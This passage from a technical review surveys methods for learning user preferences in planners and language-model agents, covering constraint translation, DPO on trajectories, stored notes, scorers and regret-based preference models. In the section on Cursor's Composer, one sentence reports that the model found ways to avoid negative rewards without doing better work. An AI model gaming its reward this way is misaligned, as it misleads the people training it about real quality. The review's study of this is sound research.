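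| Reweighted | 15 (71%) | 5 (24%) | 1 (5%) |

The simple total ranks the train first only because the train was possible on every trip. The program instead multiplies the first row by five, so that the train has the same count in both rows, and then combines the rows. The plane beats the train 3 to 1 and the train beats the bike 5 to 1, so the plane should beat the bike 15 to 1. The learner then fits its network to the reweighted plans.

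In the test, the learner had to identify which of two plans a simulated user preferred. It gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got zero for declining to answer, so guessing would score zero on average. Li and colleagues deliberately made the conditions harsh by making plans feasible more often the less the user liked them.

| | Observed choices | Average score without reweighting | Average score with reweighting |
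|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 550 | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| Gold mining | 600 | 0.605 | 0.706 |

For randomly generated users, learning without reweighting did slightly worse than guessing. Reweighting would probably help less where people can usually do what they like.

### When the correction works

The program in *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009) has to know which alternatives were possible. In the tests it received the exact alternatives, because the researchers generated them at random and had not yet connected a planner. In a hospital, the log would have to show, for example, that the lift was out of order. The researchers say a complete solution is impossible, partly because people overlook options, change their minds and respond to things the program can't observe.

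The odds between two plans must also be the same in every situation. If the plane was possible only on long trips and the bike only on short ones, 15 to 1 doesn't describe any choice the traveller would face. The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. If the traveller had taken the bike twice and the train four times, it would be 6 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

Someone who picks a car over hitchhiking and a plane over a train hasn't shown whether they prefer cars to planes. In such cases the learner returns "unknown", which is more useful to an engineer than a guess.

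Comparisons of finished episodes would suit this method well, because the program already knows both options, although Li and colleagues didn't use them.

More recent work on learning methods has focused on which breakdowns succeed. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, extend a planner that queries ChatGPT when it has no method for a task. If the task is to rescue a survivor named Maria, for example, ChatGPT might suggest flying a drone to her, picking her up and flying back. The planner checks that these actions achieve the task. It then turns them into a method that can also be used for other survivors, by replacing the names with variables and working backwards to find the conditions the actions need. In two test domains, this reduced the calls to ChatGPT without reducing the number of problems solved. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition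 of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) also gets its training material from a language model.

Operators may dislike a method even if it achieves its task. It seems sensible to let language models or engineers supply the methods, and to use operators' judgements only for the probabilities.

### PlanCritic: turning a comment into constraints

A low probability makes a method less likely, while a constraint rules plans out altogether. *PlanCritic* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) derives constraints from users' comments. The test task is to clear debris from a waterway and tow a ship to a dock, using one vessel for scouting and another for removing debris. The system works as follows:

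1. The user writes a comment, such as "Don't remove any underwater debris".
2. GPT-4 restates it using the objects in the planning problem, so that each named piece of debris must stay where it is at all times. It then writes this as formal constraints.
3. A genetic algorithm copies the set of constraints and varies the copies at random. It can add, drop or negate a constraint, change "always" to "sometime", or change the object concerned. It also combines parts of different sets.
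4. A symbolic planner makes a plan for each set.
5. A neural network, the critic, reads each plan and predicts which of the user's requests it meets. The share of requests met is the score.
6. The algorithm uses the scores to produce better sets.

Burns and colleagues varied GPT-4's first translation because it might be wrong, and a small change might correct it. They used a genetic algorithm because the planner provides no gradient to guide the search.

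In the user study, participants put six predefined objectives into their own words. According to the tables, the system met 15 of 20 objectives with the genetic algorithm and 11 of 20 when the planner used GPT-4's constraints directly. (The text gives 53% for the latter, but 11 of 20 is 55%.) The genetic algorithm fixed 8 of GPT-4's 9 failures but made 4 of its 11 correct answers wrong.

The whole net gain came from one objective, which was to get the scouting vessel to the end point before the debris vessel reached its first stop. Successes on that objective rose from 2 of 6 attempts to 6 of 6. On the other five objectives combined, each version succeeded in 9 of 14 attempts.

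### Why the critic accepts near misses

In three of the four spoiled cases, the correct answer needed more than one constraint, and the genetic algorithm had altered one of them. The resulting plans completed only part of the task, such as removing one of two pieces of debris, but the critic wrongly classified them as correct.

Burns and colleagues trace this error to the training data. They generated random constraints, had the planner make plans that satisfied them, and used these as positive examples. For the negative examples, they drew other constraints at random and used an automatic plan checker to confirm that the plans broke them. A language model then rephrased all the constraints in everyday language. The critic's training examples therefore rarely included a plan that met one request and narrowly missed a similar one.

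They describe their method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but no person judged the plans that trained the critic. The critic predicts whether a plan satisfies a constraint written as a sentence, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would like the plan. However, automatic labels make the near-miss problem easy to address. A program could take a constraint that a plan satisfies, swap one object in it for another, and use the checker to find the cases where the plan now fails.

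A revised version of the paper, *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, has a larger test without participants, in which a language model rephrased the requests and a program checked the plans. The revision also adds a second domain, in which satellites take measurements.

| | User study | Larger waterway test | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
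| Correct without the genetic algorithm | 11 of 20 | 90 of 277 | 9 of 140 |
| Correct with the genetic algorithm | 15 of 20 | 132 of 277 | 47 of 140 |
| Failures repaired | 8 of 9 | 76 of 187 | 40 of 131 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 4 of 11 | 34 of 90 | 2 of 9 |
| At least one version correct | 19 of 20 | 166 of 277 | 49 of 140 |

The repair rate in the waterway task fell from 89% to 41%, while the share of correct answers made wrong hardly changed. When asked for all vessels to end at the dock, the language model alone succeeded 28 times out of 30 and the full system 3 times. Such plans need several extra actions, and the genetic algorithm often found no suitable constraints within its three rounds.

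If the rates from the larger waterway test stayed the same, the genetic algorithm would stop helping once the language model translated more than about 52% of requests correctly. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they may well be past that point. The last row of the table suggests that showing the operator both plans would be a better use of the second one. If she always recognised a correct plan, the success rate in the larger waterway test would rise from 48% to 60%.

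### Checking the rule with the person who wrote it

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) has users mark each comment as a hard rule or a soft preference. The system translates the hard rules into formal logic and back into plain language, so users can check the translations and delete any that are wrong. A language model writes the plans. A model checker, which examines every state in a plan, tests whether the plan follows the hard rules, and another language model rates how well it meets the soft preferences, from one to five stars.

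An earlier version had a slider for how strictly to enforce each constraint, but users couldn't tell what the numbers meant. In a study with 12 people, participants rated the version with both hard and soft constraints as more useful and satisfying than versions with only hard constraints or none. Its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the version with only soft constraints, but participants made fewer corrections when they had both kinds. Six participants were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation.

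Reading the rule back doesn't catch every error. The most common translation mistake was misnaming a fact, such as writing "mom external battery charger" instead of "mom takes battery charger". A rule with this mistake can look fine in plain language even though the checker can't match it to the plan.

A correctly translated rule can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues tested rules with exceptions, such as requiring a restaurant rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals cost under $30 on average. One planner found an acceptable trip in 12% of cases with the conditions from the user's original request, 55% with one correct exception added, and 8% with no conditions. Comparisons could reveal such exceptions. For example, if a nurse usually wants the robot kept out of the ward during rounds but prefers a run in which it crossed the ward with an urgent delivery, the rule probably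 needs an exception for urgent deliveries.

### Learning rules about order from comparisons

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn without written comments which order of events a user prefers. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The user most prefers that it pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind. The user can't compare pollinating only tulips with pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids.

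The program learns a preference automaton, a diagram in which each event leads from one state to another. Each state has a rank, but some ranks may not be comparable. The program can therefore learn from "cannot compare" answers, which a Bradley–Terry fit has to leave out.

The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 event sequences, it recovered the correct automaton in 9 of 10 trials, but each sequence was compared with half of the others, which takes at least 10,000 comparisons. With 50 sequences, it succeeded in 1 of 10 trials. The simulated answers also contained no errors. Rahmani and Fu plan to have the program choose its questions, which might considerably reduce the number of comparisons.

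### Comparison with a numerical score

| What the system learns | Readability | Undoing one change | Data used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a score | Good if there are few features | Reset the weight, which affects every trade-off with that feature | About 20 well-chosen comparisons for one controller |
| Neural-network score | Poor | Remove the judgements and retrain | About 80 to 250 comparisons in simulation |
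| Method probabilities | Good if people wrote the methods | Reset the probabilities for one task | 100 plans, or about 600 when preferred plans were often impossible |
| Constraints from comments | Good after translation into plain language | Delete the constraint | One comment each |
| Preference automaton | Good if it is small | Remove the judgements and relearn | At least 10,000 comparisons |

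A preference can be hard to read even in symbolic form. Li and colleagues' program gives its tasks names like S3 and S5, and in larger domains it created about 60% more tasks than the hidden network had. A weighted sum of minutes and ward crossings is easier to understand.

Constraints are the easiest to undo and need the least feedback, so they suit concerns that an operator can state in a sentence. But a little feedback is enough only if someone checks how each comment is translated into a constraint, because a single misread comment can exclude every good plan. For trade-offs, such as how many minutes a quieter route is worth, learning a cost weight from a few comparisons seems better.

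Constraints also accumulate, and two reasonable ones may conflict and leave the planner with no plan, whereas a score still ranks the possible plans. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), based on interviews with travellers and travel agents, found that AI planning tools rarely helped clarify or resolve such conflicts. It recommends treating constraints as things that change during planning. For a hospital robot, that could mean storing each rule with the comment behind it and the name of the person who wrote it, so that staff know whom to ask before deleting the rule.

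## Changing how language-model agents plan

Methods and constraints are harder to locate in a language-model agent than in a symbolic planner. Suppose the hospital switches to a language-model agent that reads a delivery request, checks the lifts and the ward schedule with software tools, and writes the robot's route. If the agent keeps sending the robot through the ward, the cause could lie in the network's weights, in the agent's written instructions and stored notes, or in a separate scorer that picks among several draft plans, and feedback can change any of these.

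| Where the habit lies | What feedback turns into | What a change affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training pairs or rewards | Everyone who uses the model | Return to an earlier copy |
| Instructions | A sentence the agent reads every time | Every task | Edit the sentence |
| Stored notes | A sentence the agent looks up when it seems relevant | Usually one user | Edit or delete the note |
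| Scorer | Training examples for the scorer | Every choice between draft plans | Return to an earlier scorer |

### Training the weights on whole trajectories

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the weights using comparisons, without first fitting a separate preference score. For one pair of trajectories, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln [π(τ⁺ | u) / π₀(τ⁺ | u)] − β ln [π(τ⁻ | u) / π₀(τ⁻ | u)] ).

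- u is the request that both runs started from.
- τ⁺ is the trajectory that the operator preferred, and τ⁻ is the other one.
- π(τ | u) is the probability that the model in training gives to the agent's actions in τ. It is the product of the probabilities of the single actions, each given everything before it. Text that the tools returned doesn't count, because the agent didn't write it.
- π₀(τ | u) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
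- β sets how much a change in these probabilities counts.
- σ is the logistic function.

Training averages this loss over all pairs. It is the Bradley–Terry loss with β ln(π/π₀) as the score, so a trajectory scores above zero if training has made it more likely.

The score has this form because DPO trains the model to produce high-scoring trajectories while penalising it for moving away from its old behaviour, and β sets the size of that penalty. The best model under this trade-off multiplies each trajectory's old probability by e^(s(τ)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for s(τ) gives β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the request. The constant cancels if both trajectories answer the same request, which is another reason to compare matched runs.

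At the start, π equals π₀, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred trajectory 148 times (e⁵) as likely and the other 1/148 as likely. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.31. With β at 0.5, the same change lowers the loss to 0.007, so moving further from the old model would reduce it very little. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so it can also fall while both trajectories become less likely.

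Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of DPO on agents in *Trial and Error*. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempted each training task, and they paired its run with the expert's whenever the two earned different rewards. The environments computed these rewards automatically, so no person compared any runs. DPO on these pairs raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 on a simulated shopping site, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar science experiments.

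Repeating the cycle on the same tasks soon stopped helping. On household tasks, the agent performed worse after the second and third rounds than after imitation alone. Preference training also required a competent agent to start from. Without the imitation stage, preference training lowered the shopping reward from 17.9 to 12.5.

### Why one label also rewards the bad steps

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln π(τ | u) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual steps. Each update weights every term by the same factor, β(1 − P), where P is the probability the model already gave the operator's choice. If β is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the update pushes every step of the preferred run up with a weight of 0.05 and every step of the other run down with the same weight.

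Suppose the nurse compares two runs of the hospital agent:

- **Preferred:** check the lift, message the ward twice for no reason, take the corridor, deliver.
- **Other:** check the lift, cross the ward, deliver.

Both runs begin with the same step in the same situation, so training has no net effect on that step. It reinforces the preferred run's pointless messages as strongly as its choice of the corridor, and it discourages the other run's delivery although nothing was wrong with it. Over many comparisons, the effects on messages that appear equally often in preferred and rejected runs would roughly cancel, but an operator who gives twenty judgements can't count on that.

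This is the credit assignment problem again, and long runs make it worse. *StepOPSD* (2026) points out that a run of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) often fails because of one malformed query or premature conclusion. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a failed run as wrong from its first action. When they tried comparing single actions instead, the shopping reward fell to 8.3. Gentler training settings brought it back to 62.8, still slightly below the reward from imitation. They suspect that the final reward was a poor estimate of how good each action was.

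### Finding the steps that mattered

Replaying a run from the middle can give a better estimate. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for short groups of actions, such as the steps for getting an apple out of a fridge. GPT-4o divides an expert's trajectory into groups, and the agent writes an alternative of the same length from the start of each one. The program then continues five times from the end of each version and averages the final rewards to estimate roughly how much better the expert's version is. Training uses these pairs along with pairs of whole trajectories and pairs of single steps.

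With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 67.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for training on whole trajectories and 63.8 for training on single steps. The order of training probably explains a good part of that lead. The method starts with short groups that differ clearly in quality, and mixing all the groups from the start in a separate comparison lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3.

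*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that trains agents only on steps where a different action turns a failed run into a success. A scoring model first identifies steps where the agent's action scores low and an expert alternative scores high. The method then continues the run from the alternative action to check whether it succeeds. Each confirmed step becomes a training example made up of the situation, the better action and the worse action.

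An operator's edited plan has this form, and using one means the program doesn't have to search for the step. The edit hasn't been tested, so it seems wise to run it in simulation before training on it.

Replays take computing time, so some methods compare the recorded runs instead. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) matches each step of the preferred run with a similar step of the other run, based on the action, the tool and the agent's memory at that point. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on multi-step search questions (Bamboogle) and general assistant tasks (GAIA).

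| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Search questions | Assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories only | 61.6 | 21.3 |
| With matched steps | 76.0 | 36.2 |
| With matched steps, and less weight on pairs the model already gets right | 81.6 | 41.7 |

These are large gains, but the method labels each step according to its run, so a wasteful step in the preferred run counts as better than its match in the other one. *SALT* (2025) reduces this problem by treating steps that all runs share as neutral and giving credit or blame only to steps found only in the preferred runs or only in the others, though the nurse's pointless messages would still earn credit.

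Estimates for single steps are also noisy, because the result depends on what the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each estimate according to how much of the variation in results comes from the step itself rather than later events. This consistently improved performance on shopping, household and science tasks.

All these methods take their signal from automatic rewards or from other models. In Truong and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o checked the final answers, and the reward included small penalties for extra steps and tool calls. Replaying a step five times is easy in a simulated kitchen, but a nurse can't watch five endings for every step of a delivery. A preference score fitted to her judgements of whole runs could rate the replays instead, although its errors would also enter the training data.

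### A deployed agent that learns from its users

Developers of coding agents have begun to train them on users' behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how the company Cursor updates its agent, Composer. Cursor deploys a version of the model and computes rewards from users' responses, such as whether they kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. It then retrains the model and checks the result on its own tests before releasing it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

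Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These are small changes, but they come from people doing their own work, which is rare in this field. (The model also found ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.)

The signal comes from people's behavior rather than from preferences they state. A programmer may delete an edit because the project changed, but in the training data this looks the same as rejecting a bad edit. The rewards also combine the responses of all users, so the result suits the average user rather than any particular one. A hospital with only a few nurses would have far too little data for this method.

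Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on written feedback about single turns. The feedback changes the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs at one turn, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model closer to the new probabilities for that turn only. In principle, the same method could apply an operator's comment about a pointless message to that message alone.

### From a comment to a stored note

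Stored notes need much less data, and they don't change the agent for anyone else. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system in which a comment goes through these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the user comments, for example "Actually, I like Sprite most now".
2. A language model decides whether the comment contains anything personal worth keeping. It discards "Thank you".
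3. A language model shortens the rest to a note.
4. The program looks for the most similar note it already has for this user. If the two are similar enough, a language model merges them and the result replaces the old text. Otherwise the program adds a new note.
5. When the next request arrives, the program searches the notes for those closest in meaning to the request and the current scene. It puts a summary of them in front of the agent before the agent chooses an action.

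When someone edits a plan, a person or a program still has to put the edit into words. The nurse's edit could mean "always use the corridor", "use the corridor in the afternoon" or "use the corridor when the ward is busy". Asking her which she meant takes a few seconds and could prevent weeks of wrong routes.

Liang and colleagues tested the system with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. After the agent learned each user's preferences from feedback, the researchers tested it on new requests without feedback. They then changed the preferences and repeated the learning and testing. The table shows the percentage of requests the agent handled correctly.

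| | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Notes from questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Notes from corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Notes from both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the benefit came from corrections after the action. Adding questions beforehand raised the final scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, but it spared users many mistakes early in learning.

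Language models played the household users, and a fixed rule judged the shoppers' purchases and named the feature that was wrong. These simulated users corrected mistakes reliably and specifically. A busy nurse will leave many mistakes uncorrected, so the agent would learn more slowly than the table shows.

### Notes that are too broad or out of date

Liang and colleagues illustrate both problems with a user called Kate. On the first day she asks for a drink, and the agent learns that her favourite is Coke. On the second day the agent brings Coke again, but she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she has switched to coffee.

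The first mistake comes from a note without a condition, and the second from a note that is no longer correct. Asking questions beforehand prevents neither, because an agent with a clear note sees no reason to ask. This explains the 35.7% in the table. After the household users' preferences changed, the agent that learned only from questions rarely asked questions anymore and did worse than an agent with no notes.

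Liang and colleagues also derive a bound on the expected number of mistakes. Suppose a user's preferences change K times over T requests, and a share γ of the requests is ambiguous. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, each with m equally likely answers, and corrects its notes after the first mistake following each change, the number of mistakes is at most about

K + γT / mᵏ.

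Suppose there are 100 requests, 20 of them ambiguous, two questions with four answers each, and three changes of preference. The bound is then 3 + 20/16, or about four mistakes. It assumes that one correction fixes everything that a change made wrong. In practice, a nurse who moves to another ward may change a dozen preferences at once, and each outdated note could cause a separate mistake.

The search can also miss a relevant note, such as one about the doctors' rounds when the request only mentions insulin for station four. It seems sensible to put the few rules that always apply into the instructions, and to store every other note with its date and the condition under which it applies, so that the agent can ask again about old ones.

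### Inferring preferences that nobody stated

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* notes that stated preferences are informative but scarce, so agents often have to infer preferences from behaviour. The Preference-based Planning benchmark tests how well they do this. It first appeared in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (2025), and *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results with newer models. The benchmark contains 290 preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it, and 5,000 test cases in simulated homes, offices and shops. The agent sees three demonstrations without explanation, then gets a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple".

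The researchers counted how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's plan into the correct one. Correct plans had about 16 actions when the preference concerned how to handle things or where to put them, and about 36 when it concerned the order of tasks.

| Model and input | Type of preference | Planning directly | Stating the preference first | Given the true preference |
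|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Handling and placement | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Order of tasks | 24.5 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, exact action logs | Handling and placement | 6.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, exact action logs | Order of tasks | 21.9 | 12.5 | 9.8 |

For handling and placement, nearly all the errors come from not knowing the preference, since the models plan almost perfectly once they have it. Planning the order of tasks remains difficult even when the models know the preference. Writing the preference down before planning cut the errors by about half. Much of that gain came from prompting the model to consider preferences at all, but the operator can also read and correct a written preference.

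GPT-5.5 named the right preference in 85% of cases from action logs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 58% from video. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 still got 82% right for handling and placement, but only 19% for the order of tasks. Many of the benchmark's placement preferences are therefore ones that common sense would suggest anyway. The designers defined the preferences and generated the demonstrations in a simulator, and real people may have stranger habits. (Liang and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated users unconventional tastes, and their agent without notes did poorly.)

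The benchmark also gives the agent the relevant demonstrations, which a deployed agent would first have to find in its records. In *PersONAL* (2025), another benchmark, the agent gets a description of who owns what and must then find an object such as Lily's backpack. The systems tested still performed far worse than people.

### Scorers that choose among plans

An agent can write several plans, or carry out several runs in a safe copy of the environment, and let a scorer pick the best. This changes what the agent does without changing its weights. The scorer can be a reward model that gives each trajectory a number, or a language model that compares two trajectories and picks the better one.

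Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well such scorers choose. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of trajectories from agents that use software tools. They built it as follows:

1. Several models attempted the same tasks with the same tools. These ordinary runs make up 70% of the trajectories.
2. For another 22%, a language model made small changes to the text of good runs, such as ignoring an updated constraint, and left the recorded tool calls alone. For the last 8%, a program inserted faults, such as a wrong budget or a pointless retry.
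3. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median counted. Strong disagreements went to a further review, and the researchers discarded cases that stayed unclear.
4. They paired a strong trajectory with a weaker one for the same task, often only one point lower and similar in length and style.
5. A separate model judge compared the two directly, and only pairs on which it agreed stayed in.

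The labels therefore come from language models. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.71 for complex planning and 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests, where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can judge such pairs consistently, but it is weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same labels as the models.

Guessing would get 50% right. The table compares the best scorer for each type of task with GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus, which had the highest average.

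| Type of task | Pairs | Best scorer | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 144 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Planning, one request, hard | 158 | 74.8% | 74.7% | 62.2% |
| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 75.0% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 68.8% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 75.4% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| Tools irrelevant or unavailable | 275 | 75.6% | 63.7% | 69.7% |
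| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 84.8% | 55.9% | 84.8% |

Qwen-Plus averaged 70.0% over the seven types, and the best reward model averaged 69.2%. Some of the groups are small, so GPT-5's 45.8% on 73 pairs is statistically no different from guessing. But no scorer did well on every type, so a hospital can't choose one by its average.

The scorers made systematic mistakes. When the user changed the request halfway, weak scorers often preferred the run that completed the original plan. They also preferred unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and gave credit for retrying a failed call even if the agent repeated it unchanged. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell with length, and several scorers did worse than chance above 32,000, although the benchmark can contain only a few pairs that long. Newer models may do better, but a scorer with these biases would favour a delivery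 agent that unnecessarily checks the lift five times.

Training on records of real use may help. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a scorer for coding agents that learned from records of people working with an agent. Few of these records contain human feedback, so the scorer also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour that a program can derive from every record. On standard programming tasks, where automatic tests determine success, using the scorer to pick one of eight attempts beat picking at random by 15.9 points, counting only cases where the choice could affect the result.

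A scorer can also give feedback during a run. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small models trained on a larger model's critiques raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Those critiques used no human judgements.

Before a scorer chooses plans for a hospital, it should be tested on pairs of plans that the hospital's own nurses have judged. Testing on a hundred pairs would measure an accuracy of 70% to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a useful scorer from random guessing.

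## Whether people judge the decision or its result

A nurse who says that one robot delivery was better than another may mean that the robot made a better decision or that the result was better. The two can differ when luck affects the result, and a planner trained without separating them can learn to take bad risks.

### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose the hospital robot has a safe route that always takes 10 minutes. A risky route, through a lift that sometimes jams, takes 6 minutes 80% of the time and 40 minutes the other 20%. The risky route averages 12.8 minutes (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 40), so the safe route is better if the hospital wants a low average delivery time.

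The nurse compares one run of each route and makes no random errors: she always prefers the run that arrived sooner, so the risky route wins 80% of the comparisons. If the program gives each route a single score, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the risky route ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, ahead. The planner then sends the robot to the lift every time. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't shrink it, because the risky route still wins 80% of them.

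Basing each judgement on more runs would help. If she compared the total time of five runs of each route, she would prefer the safe route whenever at least one risky run got stuck, which happens 67% of the time.

The program can also score the time taken instead of the route. It then learns that s(6) > s(10) > s(40), and the planner averages the scores of each route's possible results. The risky route has an average score of 0.8 × s(6) + 0.2 × s(40), and the safe route has a score of s(10). The planner chooses the safe route if the drop in score from 10 to 40 minutes is more than four times the drop from 6 to 10. Pref-MCTS does this averaging automatically, provided its simulator jams the lift one time in five.

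The planner now needs the size of each drop, which comparisons measure poorly. Suppose each extra minute is half a point worse for the nurse, so the two drops are 15 points and 2 points. She will almost always prefer 10 minutes to 40. If the larger drop were only 6 points, she would still prefer 10 minutes 99.75% of the time, but the planner would choose the risky route. A hundred answers all favoring 10 minutes would barely help distinguish the two cases, because they would occur 78% of the time with a drop of 6 and almost always with a drop of 15.

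A score with one fixed weight per minute gets this example right, because it makes 30 lost minutes count 7.5 times as much as 4. A fixed weight is wrong when some minutes matter more than others, as when a medicine becomes useless after half an hour.

Whitfill and Slocum used over 25,000 judgements from five labellers to test how well comparisons recover the strength of preferences between chatbot answers. A model trained on the amounts labellers said they would pay predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the quantity it had to predict.

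### Partial return and regret

Most methods assume that people judge by partial return, the sum R of the rewards within a trajectory or clip:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ is the logistic function.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes regret instead. Let V(s) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if it must first take action a. Then

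regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], with the sum running over the steps, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

The best action adds nothing to regret, and any other action adds a positive amount.

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out close to crashing and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −5 and the crash a reward of −100. The first clip has the higher partial return, 0 compared with −5, because it ends before the crash. But its regret is 100, while the second clip's regret is zero because a scrape was the best result still possible.

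*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) adds a third model, the change in expected return. It is R + V(end) − V(start), so it accounts for the state the agent ends in but doesn't correct for luck. The table shows how all three models score the car and a lucky 6-minute run, with one point subtracted for each minute of delivery.

| Model of judgement | Preferred car clip | Lucky risky run or safe run |
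|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Heading for the wall, by 5 | Risky run, by 4 |
| Change in expected return | Escaping with a scrape, by 100 | Risky run, by 4 |
| Regret | Escaping with a scrape, by 100 | Safe run, by 2.8 |

If the lift jams, the safe run scores 30 points higher under the first two models, while under regret it still scores 2.8 higher. When chance plays no part, all three models agree on complete deliveries from the same start, because the starting value is the same and nothing follows the end. The choice of model therefore matters for short clips and for runs that involve chance.

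### What each kind of judgement can reveal

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also compares what a program could learn from each kind of judge, given unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips. The answers are sufficient if every reward function that best fits them leads to the same best behaviour as the true one.

When people compare clips by regret, their answers show which actions are best in each state, because clips with zero regret rank above all others and contain only best actions.

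Answers based on partial return can fail to show which action is better. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal odds. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A judge who goes by results and never makes mistakes ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A judge who goes by regret ranks both risky runs above the safe one when the prize is 11, and both below it when the prize is 9.

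Preferences based on partial return also don't determine the zero point of the step scores, whereas preferences based on regret do, because shifting the zero point in a way that changed which actions are best would also change the judge's answers.

The proof assumes that the judge knows the best action in every situation, but a nurse who doesn't know how often the lift jams can't judge by regret.

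### What 50 people's judgements looked like

The researchers tested both models on judgements from people recruited online. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

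The regret model predicted unseen judgements better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual answers well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 57% for people's actual answers under regret and 54% under partial return.

The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 judgements or more, rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 judgements, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced worse driving than random moves.

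Nothing in this game happened by chance, so regret and change in expected return made identical predictions. The results show that people consider where a clip starts and where it leads, but not that they ignore luck, which the risky route depends on.

### Reading regret as reward

Methods that assume partial return often work well even though people seem to judge differently. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret, a program that fits a score to each step so that the sums explain people's answers will find the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the negative of the step's regret.

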